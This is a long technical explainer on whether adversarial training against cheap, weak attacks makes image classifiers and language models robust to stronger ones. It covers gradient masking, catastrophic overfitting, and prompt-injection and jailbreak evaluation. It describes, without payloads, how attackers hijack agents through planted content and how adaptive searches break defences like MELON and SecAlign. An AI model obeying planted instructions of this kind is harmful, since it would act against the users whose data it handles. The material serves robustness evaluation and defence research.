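# Does training against weak, cheap adversaries protect models from strong ones?

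## What is a weak adversary, and in what ways can an attacker be stronger?

Adversarial training is a way of making a machine-learning model behave correctly on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make it fail. In image recognition, these are pictures changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier name the wrong object. For a language model, they are texts that get it to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Developers attack the model, train it to respond correctly to the attacked inputs, and repeat.

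The repetition makes the method compute-intensive. An altered input that fools the model now may fail a few hundred updates later. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, regenerated theirs throughout training so that they always worked against the current version of the model. The attack therefore runs inside every training step, tens of thousands of times even in a small experiment, and the compute it needs limits which models can be trained this way. Developers have therefore turned to attacks that need less compute. Whether a model trained on those attacks also withstands an attacker with more time or more skill is a separate question, and "more skill" can mean several things.

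### The objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form, a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,W_\theta(x,y)\,\big],\qquad W_\theta(x,y)=\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Here $x$ is an input, such as an image, $y$ is its correct label, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of such pairs. The model $f$ has weights $\theta$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as the model's output departs from $y$. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the input, chosen from the set $\Delta$. This set is the central formal part of the threat model, which states what an attacker may change, what it knows and what resources it may use. For images, the usual $\Delta$ lets the attacker shift every colour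 value by at most $\varepsilon$, often 8/255, or about three per cent of the full range. The inner maximisation searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most, and $W_\theta(x,y)$ is the loss at that change. $\mathbb{E}$ averages this loss over the data, and the outer minimisation searches for weights that keep the average low.

In practice, a training step finds a $\delta$ that gives a high loss, freezes it, and updates the weights on $x+\delta$ as if it were an ordinary input. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this for smooth functions, because at the worst $\delta$ the direction that lowers the loss on that one input also lowers the whole objective. Neural networks do not meet the theorem's conditions exactly, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, but they still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily. A weak adversary is an attack that tends to return a $\delta$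 whose loss is far below the maximum, and the theorem does not justify training on such a $\delta$.

### Two attacks and what they cost

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats the loss as if it were a straight slope around $x$. The gradient $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ gives the slope for each pixel value. On a straight slope the best move is to push every value as far as the rules permit, in whichever direction raises the loss:

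$$\delta = \varepsilon\cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),y)\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM because the earlier search procedure, a constrained optimisation for each image, took too much compute to use in a training loop. They showed that FGSM finds the exact worst-case change for logistic regression, which is a linear model. On a deep network, it is only as good as its linear approximation of the loss. An attack's weakness therefore depends on the model it is used against, and an attack that takes little compute is not necessarily weak. Mądry and colleagues found that for small $\varepsilon$ the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM lands near the examples a longer search would find. For large $\varepsilon$, networks overfitted to the narrow set of examples FGSM produces.

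Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_{\Delta}\Big(\delta^{t} + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t}),y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi_\Delta$ moves the result back into the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. For the $\varepsilon$ limit, this means clipping each value to between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The search usually starts from a random point in $\Delta$, and an attacker can restart it from several such points and keep the result that is worst for the model. PGD-10 takes ten steps.

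We can compare how much compute each kind of training takes by counting gradient passes, each of which runs the network forward to get the loss and backward to get a gradient. Ordinary training needs one pass per batch of data. Training against FGSM needs two, one to build the attack and one to update the weights. Training against PGD with $N$ steps needs $N$ to build the attack and one to update the weights, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the same total of $N+1$. Training against PGD-10 therefore takes 11 passes per batch, which is 5.5 times as much compute as training against FGSM and 11 times as much as ordinary training.

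The count is a little high, because an attack step needs the gradient only for the image, not for the weights. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that an ordinary training step takes as much computation as three forward passes, and an attack step as much as two. By that estimate, PGD-10 training takes the equivalent of 23 forward passes and FGSM training 5, a ratio of 4.6. The difference in measured training time is smaller still. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) trained the same small network with more than twenty methods on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. PGD training took 6,954 seconds and FGSM training 1,996, a ratio of about 3.5. The ratio was the same on the larger Tiny-ImageNet.

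Better engineering has shortened both multi-step and single-step adversarial training. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2019) puts the original seven-step training of one CIFAR-10 network at about four days on a single graphics processor. *Fast is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) used better learning-rate schedules and lower-precision arithmetic to cut seven-step training (PGD-7) to 69 minutes and single-step training (FGSM) to about 12. Adversarial training still multiplies the time that ordinary training takes, so it adds the most time for the largest models. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason multi-step training scales badly to large datasets and deep networks. Attacks on language models take far more computation. One run of GCG, a gradient-guided search for wording that makes a language model comply,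 can take 500 steps of 512 queries each to produce a single short suffix.

### Why a weak attack flatters the model

Suppose an attack $A$ returns the change $\delta_A$ for some input. Since $\delta_A$ is itself a member of $\Delta$, its loss cannot exceed the largest loss in $\Delta$:

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_A),y\big)\ \le\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)$$

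Any attack, however clumsy, gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss for each input, and therefore on the average. This is also true if the loss counts mistakes, with one for a wrong answer and zero for a right one. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a named attack, is therefore never lower than the model's accuracy against a perfect attacker on the same inputs. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, contrast this with ordinary testing, where the loss on held-out data is an unbiased estimate of the true loss. Under attack, the error is always in the model's favour.

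Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with PGD-7. The same network classified 56.1% of test images correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. Testing it with FGSM alone would have overstated its accuracy under PGD-20 by about ten points.

The robustness gap puts a number on this:

$$\text{gap} = \text{robust accuracy under the training attack} - \text{robust accuracy under the strongest attack known}$$

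With PGD-20 as the strongest attack in that comparison, the gap is 4.2 points. Uesato and colleagues define a related quantity, obscurity, as the true worst-case loss minus the loss that a given attack finds. Obscurity can't be computed exactly for a large network because the true worst-case loss is unknown. The robustness gap uses the best available attack instead, so it is a lower bound that grows whenever someone invents a better attack. Certificates, which are mathematical proofs of robustness, give an upper bound on the worst-case loss. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) observes that the two bounds are usually far apart and that most certification methods have not scaled to large datasets, let alone to language models.

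The gap can be much larger than four points. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, measured a network whose FGSM training had collapsed, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. The network's accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%, while ten-step PGD broke it.

The inequality causes more problems in training than in testing. The outer minimisation lowers the loss that the attack finds, but the worst-case loss may not fall with it. A low training loss can't show whether the model has become robust or its weights have changed so that the attack searches badly, which is called gradient masking.

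### Language models: safety training and its attackers

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a vast body of text. This training doesn't distinguish harmful text from harmless text, so developers add safety training. In fine-tuning on examples, people or other models write sample conversations, some of them with refusals, and the developer trains the model to reproduce the answers. In preference training, a rater picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the model is trained to make the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader (often another model) scores them, and each update raises the probability of the answers that scored well.

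Any of these becomes adversarial training once the prompts include attacks. $\delta$ is then a change to the text, and the loss is high when the model complies with something it should have refused. The inner maximisation varies. A developer can search for new attacks against the current model, or skip the search and use a fixed list of old ones.

The two main kinds of attack are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user writes an input that gets the model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads for a user, to try to change what the agent does, for instance to make it forward private files. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who analysed a large public prompt injection competition, list emails, documents and code repositories among the places where attackers can plant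 instructions. NIST, the US standards agency, also calls these attacks agent hijacking.

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of cases in which an attack works. Attackers can try again, so testers also report ASR@k, which counts a case as a success for the attacker if any of $k$ attempts works. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, an older Anthropic model had an ASR of 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate at a hundred would exceed 99%. The gap suggests that attacks succeed quickly in some cases and fail many times in others, a difference that a single-attempt rate doesn't show.

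A low attack success rate (ASR), like a high robust accuracy, can overstate a model's robustness, because it may reflect a weak attacker rather than a robust model. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, thinks frontier models' current training has made prompt injection much harder. He still advises against deploying a system where an injection could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach could still succeed after 6,000 failed attempts.

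### Five meanings of "stronger"

An attacker can search longer, make a larger change, make a different kind of change, know more about the defence, or have more access to the model. Whether training against weak attacks protects a model can depend on which of these the attacker does. Longer search, knowledge of the defence and more access leave the set $\Delta$ unchanged and bring the attacker closer to the maximum in the training objective. A larger or different change replaces $\Delta$ with another set, where even a perfect solution of the original objective guarantees nothing. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies this distinction to attacks from outside the stated threat model. Such an attack is worth publishing because it may show that the defence is of limited use, but it does not break the defence, which was never claimed to stop it.

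The simplest way for an attacker to be stronger is to search for longer. In Pan and Yao's tests, one PGD-trained network had an accuracy of 48.35% under PGD-10, 46.74% under PGD-20 and 46.31% under PGD-50. The forty extra steps lowered accuracy by two points, mostly in the first ten. AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks, lowered it further to 44.33%, so a better search still helped when extra PGD steps had almost stopped making a difference. Mądry and colleagues had expected diminishing returns like these. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images, found that the final losses clustered tightly, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

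Text attacks show no such early plateau. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent operating a graphical interface without added safeguards, the success rate of prompt injection rose from 17.8% at one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. Skill matters as well as persistence. OpenAI reports that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, found a working injection against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

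Researchers disagree about whether making the search slower counts as protection. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that two defences may be equally robust even if attacks take ten seconds to generate against one and one second against the other. Schwinn and colleagues would include computing effort in the threat model, because real attackers have budgets. Slowing the search protects much less if the attacker can reuse the resulting jailbreak, because the search then needs to succeed only once instead of starting afresh against each target.

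For images, allowing a larger change simply means raising $\varepsilon$. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with a limit of 0.3, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and its accuracy dropped sharply just past that value. The limit also has a natural ceiling, because an attacker who may move each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same grey square, which no classifier could be expected to label correctly. Text has no agreed $\varepsilon$ and no such ceiling. An attacker who may append 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has $10^{100}$ possible suffixes, and one who may append 40 has $10^{200}$. The longer prompt can still carry the same harmful request, so a developer cannot dismiss it as unfair.

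*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) tests a different kind of change, artificial snow. The attack optimises the snowflakes to mislead the classifier, and a light optimised fall does more harm than a heavy random one. A per-pixel limit doesn't describe this change well. With language models, an attacker can type an attack into the chat or hide it in content that an agent reads. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of those hidden in external content. These are separate tests with separate attacks, so the 75-fold difference doesn't cleanly measure the channel's effect, but a developer who looked only at the chat figure would have badly underestimated the agent's vulnerability.

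Knowledge of the defence matters most when the defence is an extra component around the model. Some image defences, for example, clean up a picture before classifying it. An attacker who does not know about the cleaning step targets only the classifier, and the cleaning may remove the attack, whereas an informed attacker targets the whole pipeline. One such denoiser kept 75% accuracy under its original style of evaluation, but an attack by Uesato and colleagues reduced this to 0%. MELON, a comparable defence for language agents, detects injections by running the agent twice, the second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction probably came from the material it read. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) reached 76% ASR against MELON with an automated search that had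 no knowledge of the mechanism. With full knowledge, the search found injections that trigger no harmful action in the summarising run, and ASR rose to 95%.

Attackers differ in their access to the model. Nasr and colleagues distinguish white-box access (weights, internal states and gradients) from two black-box settings, one that exposes output probabilities and one that exposes only the final text. For images, the difference is large. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 64.2% accuracy against PGD-7 attacks computed on an independently trained copy, and 50.0% when the attacker could use the network's own gradients.

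For text, greater access to the model has helped attackers less, because gradients poorly predict which word swaps will work. Against RPO, a defence that adds a protective prompt, Nasr and colleagues got 96% ASR with a gradient attack and 98% with a reinforcement-learning attack that writes ordinary prose. The white-box attacks that people can run on language models are often worse than text-only ones, so a model that withstands GCG may still fail against a patient person who can only chat with it. This complicates a convention from image research, where Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box testing because a model that survives it will also survive attackers who see less. That is true of the best possible white-box attack, but not always of the ones people can run.

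## How can a model defeat its training attack without becoming robust?

Training against a weak attack can end with a robust network, or with one whose masked gradients make the attack miss harmful inputs that still exist. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that for a sufficiently flexible network both outcomes are global minima of single-step training. Writing $\mathcal{L}(\delta)$ for the loss after a change $\delta$, a robust network satisfies

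$$\mathcal{L}(\delta_{\text{FGSM}})\approx\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathcal{L}(\delta)\approx 0$$

and a network with masked gradients satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}(\delta_{\text{FGSM}})\ll\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathcal{L}(\delta)$$

Masking is possible because the model's weights determine both which perturbed image the attack produces and the loss on that image. FGSM uses a single gradient, taken at the original image, so a small bend in the loss near that image can make the attack perturb it in the wrong direction. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, where a system scores well on its formal objective by behaving in a way its designer did not intend.

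### A worked example

Suppose the attacker can move an image along one direction only, by an amount $d$ between −1 and 1, and the loss along that direction is

$$\ell(d)=1-0.1d+0.9d^3,\qquad \ell'(d)=-0.1+2.7d^2$$

At the clean image, $d=0$, the loss is 1 and its slope is −0.1, so the loss rises slightly to the left. FGSM follows that slope to $d=-1$, where the loss is $1+0.1-0.9=0.2$, so the attack has made the image easier to classify.

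PGD does only slightly better. Starting from 0 with small steps, it moves left until the slope reaches zero, at $d=-\sqrt{0.1/2.7}\approx-0.19$. The loss there is about 1.013 and falls on either side, so more steps don't increase it. If PGD starts from $d=0.5$ instead, the slope is +0.575, and it moves right until it reaches the true maximum at $d=1$, where the loss is 1.8. Any starting point to the right of 0.19 leads there. These points make up about 40% of the allowed range, so ten random restarts would almost certainly find the maximum. A real image can be changed in thousands of directions, and good starting points may be much rarer.

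Training needs to change very little to produce this curve. If the slope at 0 were +0.1 instead of −0.1, FGSM would move right and find the worst-case loss, 2.0. Changing the slope to −0.1 reduces the loss FGSM finds from 2.0 to 0.2, but the worst-case loss only from 2.0 to 1.8.

### Label leaking and transferred attacks

The first large experiments with single-step training produced a result as odd as the 0.2 in the example, because an attack meant to lower a network's accuracy raised it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained a network called Inception v3 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. After training against FGSM, the network correctly classified 76.6% of clean validation images, and 88.7% of the same images after an FGSM attack with $\varepsilon=8$ on the 0–255 colour scale.

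Kurakin and colleagues called the cause label leaking. FGSM uses the image's true label to compute the change, and its single step produces a simple, regular pattern from which the network can learn to recover the label. They counted a label as leaked if the network classified the attacked image correctly when the attack used the true label, but incorrectly when it did not. They tested the explanation by switching to a single-step attack that pushes the image towards the class the network rated least likely, without using the true label. Accuracy under attack went back below clean accuracy, at 73.4% against 77.3%. The effect also disappeared with multi-step attacks, presumably because their patterns are less predictable.

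Leaking can go unnoticed when it is rare. Kurakin and colleagues rechecked a digit classifier from Goodfellow's earlier work and found that it leaked 79 labels in a test set of 10,000. The attack caused far more errors than the leaks prevented, so the total number of errors looked normal.

Stopping the leak did not make the ImageNet network robust. With $\varepsilon=16$, the network trained on the least-likely-class attack got 73.9% of images right under that attack but only 1.5% under a multi-step version of it, compared with 0.7% for a network with no adversarial training. Kurakin and colleagues still saw some protection in practice, because multi-step attacks computed on one network often failed on another. An attacker without access to the weights would therefore have to rely on single-step attacks, which the network seemed to resist.

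Tramèr and colleagues tested the same network and found that it did not resist them. A single-step attack computed with the network's own gradients caused errors on 26.6% of images, while the same kind of attack computed on an ordinary Inception v4 network and then transferred caused errors on 36.3%. The defended network's own gradients had become less useful for finding its weaknesses than those of a different network.

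They also measured the masking directly. On an ordinary Inception v3, the single-step attack reached 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack found, but on the adversarially trained version it reached only 7%. The adversarially trained version's gradients were larger on average (0.17 against 0.10), so the problem was their direction. Attacks computed on it were also weaker against other models. They fooled the ordinary Inception v4 on 31.1% of images, whereas attacks computed on the ordinary Inception v3 fooled it on 39.2%. The adversarially trained network had therefore learned to generate weak perturbations, since merely learning to withstand strong ones would not easily explain why its attacks were weaker against other models.

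To get past the bend near the image, Tramèr and colleagues took a random step first and then followed the gradient. In the worked example, a random half-step lands on 0.5 or −0.5. A gradient step of the same length then reaches $d=1$ from 0.5, but only $d=0$ from −0.5. On the trained Inception v3, this raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps raised it to only 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than one chosen by the gradient. On the untrained network, two gradient steps worked better, with an error rate of 86.3% compared with 80.0% for the random start.

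Tramèr and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits using the improved attack, a randomised single step. It got over 90% accuracy against that attack but 18.0% against PGD with 20 steps. They proposed ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the training attacks from other networks whose weights stay fixed, so the network being trained can't weaken those attacks by distorting its own gradients. On Inception v3, the error rate under the worst transferred attack fell from 40.8% to 33.4%. An attacker with access to the weights could still break the network with a multi-step attack, so the method reduced masking without solving the original objective.

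### Masking that comes from the design

In these experiments the network learned to mask its gradients during training. Designers can also build masking into a defence, often by accident. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on unusable gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

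One of the seven shows that a training attack with many steps can still be weak. Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The encoding changes in steps, so a small change in colour usually has no effect and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Its designers combined it with adversarial training against a seven-step attack adapted to the encoding, and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues ran the network with the real encoding but computed gradients through a smooth approximation of it, and accuracy fell to 30%. A network trained on ordinary PGD, without the encoding, kept 47%. The seven-step attack had followed poor gradients, so the network had adapted to an attack that missed most of the harmful inputs.

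Other defences in the study added randomness, which makes any single gradient unreliable. One resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. It kept 32.8% accuracy against its designers' strongest attack, and they considered it computationally impossible to search over many more random patterns. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to zero by averaging the gradient over random draws. Another group of defences ran a long optimisation on each image before classifying it, so gradients shrank or exploded as they passed back through the steps. Replacing the difficult part with a simpler approximation again gave the attack a usable gradient.

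Uesato and colleagues used SPSA, an attack that doesn't need gradients. It nudges all the pixels at once in a random pattern, measures the loss, nudges them the opposite way, measures again, and averages many such comparisons to choose a direction. The nudges have a definite size, so a tiny bend in the loss matters less. In the worked example, nudges of 0.5 give losses of 1.0625 on the right and 0.9375 on the left, so SPSA correctly moves right, although the gradient at 0 points left. SPSA cut the accuracy of one defence, which uses a generative model to clean up images, from 75% to under 10%. It is useful for testing, but it takes orders of magnitude more computation than a gradient attack, which makes it impractical inside a training loop.

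Gradient masking can also come from limited numerical precision. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in image classifiers trained on voting data. The networks were often so confident that the computer rounded the probability of one class to exactly 1 and the other to exactly 0, which left the attack with no gradient to follow. Modifying the attack's loss function overcame the problem.

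### Signs of masking

Athalye and colleagues list behaviours that suggest an attack is failing because of masking. Most of them appear when comparing two attacks, one of which is known in advance to be stronger. If the weaker attack does better, the stronger one has not found the maximum loss.

| Sign | Why it points to a failed search | In the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| One step beats many steps | Extra steps should improve on what one step finds | A random half-step plus one gradient step reaches 1.8 half the time, while PGD from 0 stays at 1.013 |
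| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | An attacker with full access can run every black-box attack too | Copying the direction from a network with slope +0.1 gives 1.8 |
| Random guesses find harmful inputs that gradient attacks miss | A useful gradient should be a better guide than chance | About 31% of random points have a higher loss than PGD finds from 0 |
| A larger allowed change does not raise the success rate | The larger set contains every input in the smaller one | PGD from 0 stops at −0.19 however wide the range |
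| Unlimited changes succeed in under 100% of cases | The attacker could replace the whole picture | The loss rises without limit to the right, but PGD from 0 still finds 1.013 |

If accuracy stops falling as PGD takes more steps, the search may have found the worst input, or it may be stuck. In the example, PGD settles at 1.013 just as it would at a true maximum. Restarting it elsewhere or running a different kind of attack can show which has happened, so Mądry and colleagues' many restarts were more informative than extra steps from one starting point.

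PGD-trained models have mostly passed such tests. Uesato and colleagues attacked a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network with SPSA and measured 51% accuracy, compared with 47% under PGD. Only 0.2% of images fooled the network under SPSA but not under PGD. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar result for a stronger network, with 64.9% accuracy under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD. The two attacks usually converged to similar losses. But *Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that, on some datasets, a black-box attack was considerably stronger than PGD against PGD-trained models. Training with many steps makes masking less likely but doesn't rule it out.

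Passing the tests doesn't prove that a model is robust. An undefended network can pass them all and still fail under almost any attack, because its gradients work normally. A pass is only limited evidence that the measured accuracy is correct. If the loss is flat except for a spike covering one millionth of the allowed range, gradient attacks have nothing to follow towards it, 100,000 random guesses miss it about 90% of the time, and a transferred attack finds it only if another network has the same weakness. The attacks can therefore all agree on an accuracy that is too high. Athalye and colleagues say that their list may not cover every case, and Uesato and colleagues call their own evidence on PGD training "far from conclusive". AutoAttack later lowered the reported accuracy of many defences that had looked sound.

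Masking can also be partial. A network may have removed some harmful inputs and only hidden others from the attack, so a sign of masking doesn't mean all its robustness is false. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes treating masking as a matter of degree and offers several metrics for tracking it, much as developers track overfitting with validation accuracy.

### Does the same thing happen in language models?

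Language models can have misleading gradients too, but a failed text attack is weaker evidence of masking, because searching over words is difficult even when nobody has defended the model. GCG, the gradient-guided text search, uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible token swap would help the attack, and these estimates can mislead the search even on an undefended model. *ADAPT* (2026) points out that GCG assumes a gradient can predict the effect of replacing a whole token. However, a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and a token swap is a large change. *TAO-Attack* (2026) identifies a further flaw, which is that GCG's ranking mixes up the direction of a swap with its size, so it may prefer a distant token in a poor direction to a closer one in a good direction.

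GCG also has a safeguard that FGSM lacks. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) explains that GCG uses the gradient only to list candidates, then runs the model on a sample of them and keeps the one with the best true loss. A misleading gradient sends FGSM straight to the wrong end of the range, while GCG still keeps the best candidate it tests from a poor list.

Better algorithms can therefore succeed more often with the same access to the same model. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed new white-box search algorithms and tested them on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model for screening content. The best reached an ASR of up to 80% on held-out requests, while more than 30 existing algorithms reached at most 50%. The 30-point difference came from the search method, but an evaluator using only the older algorithms could easily have attributed it to the model's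 robustness.

For the same reason, a black-box attack that beats a white-box one is a less reliable sign of masking in text than in images. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) compared the two on models trained to forget hazardous knowledge, which is called unlearning. The white-box attack, an enhanced GCG, was usually much more effective. On one Llama-3-8B model, it raised accuracy on biology questions from 27.4% to 62.5%, while two black-box attacks recovered nothing. But on a Zephyr-7B model unlearned by another method, a multi-turn conversational attack reached 54.1% and GCG reached 49.3%. The reversal could mean that unlearning had damaged the gradients, or that the model was more vulnerable to conversation than to a suffix.

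The closest parallel to masking in image models is RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's internal state towards a random vector whenever the forbidden subject comes up. Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, argue that RMU makes models more robust because it "impedes the adversary's ability to determine optimal updates". Uesato and colleagues would call that obscurity, and results in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) support their description. RMU cut a model's score on hazardous biology questions from 64.5% to 28.0%, and the enhanced GCG attack left it at 27.4%. Editing the weights to remove a single direction raised the score to 61.2%, so the model had kept most of the knowledge.

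An edit to the weights doesn't prove that any text input could have recovered the knowledge. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) provides better evidence that one could. It reports that an RMU model scored within 2.2 percentage points of the original model when both answered the same reworded biology questions. Together, these results fit masking well, because the gradient search found no harmful inputs even though they existed and took little skill to find.

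Defences against fine-tuning show a related pattern. Developers of open-weight models have tried to make them resist further training on harmful material. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that these safeguards leave the harmful knowledge in place and remain vulnerable to simpler attacks that need no gradients. It recommends testing with both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks.

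Attacks on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model, avoid the difficulty of discrete search because an attacker can adjust embeddings smoothly, like pixels. The image tests therefore apply more directly. Circuit breakers are a defence that disrupts a model's internal states when it begins to produce harmful content. Their developers reported that embedding attacks with no limit on their size succeeded in only 15.7% of cases on one model and 9.6% on another. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found this suspicious, since an unlimited continuous attack should reach 100%. They changed the optimiser and the starting point, and the rates rose to 57.2% and 51.7%. When they also sampled 20 responses during each attack and counted the attack as successful if any response was harmful, the rates reached 100%. The first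 increase shows that the original search had failed. The second comes partly from giving the attacker 20 chances instead of one.

*SecAlign* (2024), a defence against prompt injection, is a more ambiguous case. It uses preference training to make a model follow the user's request and ignore instructions planted in its data. GCG's loss stalled at a much higher value than on other models, and the paper suggested that language models might be easier to secure than image classifiers. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) used GCG with a different starting point. They first attacked a version of the model saved before the defence training had taken full effect, then used the resulting suffix to start the attack on the next version, and so on to the final one. In a test on 20 prompts with varied injected instructions, this succeeded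 in 80% of cases, compared with 15% for ordinary GCG with the same total number of steps. Outside attackers don't normally have the intermediate versions, but when the researchers made substitutes by blending the weights of the undefended and defended models, the attack succeeded in 90% of cases on another 20 samples.

This is like the restart from $d=0.5$, but in a far larger space. The harmful inputs existed, and GCG could reach them from a good starting point. This doesn't show that SecAlign's training distorted the gradients, because GCG is also sensitive to its starting point on undefended models. A more direct test would adapt Tramèr and colleagues' measurement to text. It would check how well the gradient ranks token swaps by their true effect on the loss, before and after the defence training. If the ranking became much worse after training, that would suggest masking. If it was already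 as poor before training, the weakness would be in GCG's search.

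## Why does robustness suddenly collapse in single-step training?

Kurakin, Tramèr and their colleagues examined networks after single-step training had ended. Wong and colleagues measured robustness during training and found that it often grows for many epochs (passes through the training data), then disappears within one or two. They named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under a multi-step attack such as PGD drops to zero, even on the training images, while the network still withstands the single-step attack it trains on. Their account of the failure was the first clear one, and it suggested why so many earlier attempts at FGSM training had produced networks with no robustness to PGD.

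Pan turns the definition into a rule that a program can apply to a training log. A run has collapsed if PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images falls by more than 30 points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three epochs, while FGSM accuracy stays above 30%.

### Small changes with large effects

Wong and colleagues trained the same network design on CIFAR-10 with several versions of FGSM and with PGD-7, all with $\varepsilon=8/255$. They tested each trained model against a 50-step PGD attack with ten random restarts.

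| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
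| The same, stopped before the collapse | 70.93% | 40.38% | 8.8 |
| PGD-7 | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Training with FGSM from the clean image left the network with no robustness, and its clean accuracy of 85.18% did not reveal this failure. Taking the same step from a random point in the allowed range gave 44.01% robust accuracy. A slightly longer step raised this to 46.06%, but with a step of 16/255 robustness collapsed again. The best single-step run came within five points of PGD-7, which took more than five times as long to train. Stopping the collapsing runs early preserved much of their robustness, but their clean accuracy was about 14 points lower than that of the fully trained random-start network.

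When single-step training doesn't collapse, the robustness can be real. Wong and colleagues checked this exactly on small networks that classify handwritten digits, using a solver that determines whether any allowed change to an image alters the network's answer. For changes of up to 0.1, the solver verified 96.8% of images as robust on a network trained with random-start FGSM and 96.7% on one trained with PGD.

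A setting that works for one $\varepsilon$ may fail for another. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tested every $\varepsilon$ from 1/255 to 16/255 on CIFAR-10. FGSM from the clean image worked up to 6/255. A random start extended this to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was again 0%. Longer training also makes a collapse more likely. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (Li, Jana and colleagues, 2020) ran the random-start method 25 times on a 100-epoch schedule, and every run had collapsed by the 70th epoch.

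### One collapse, batch by batch

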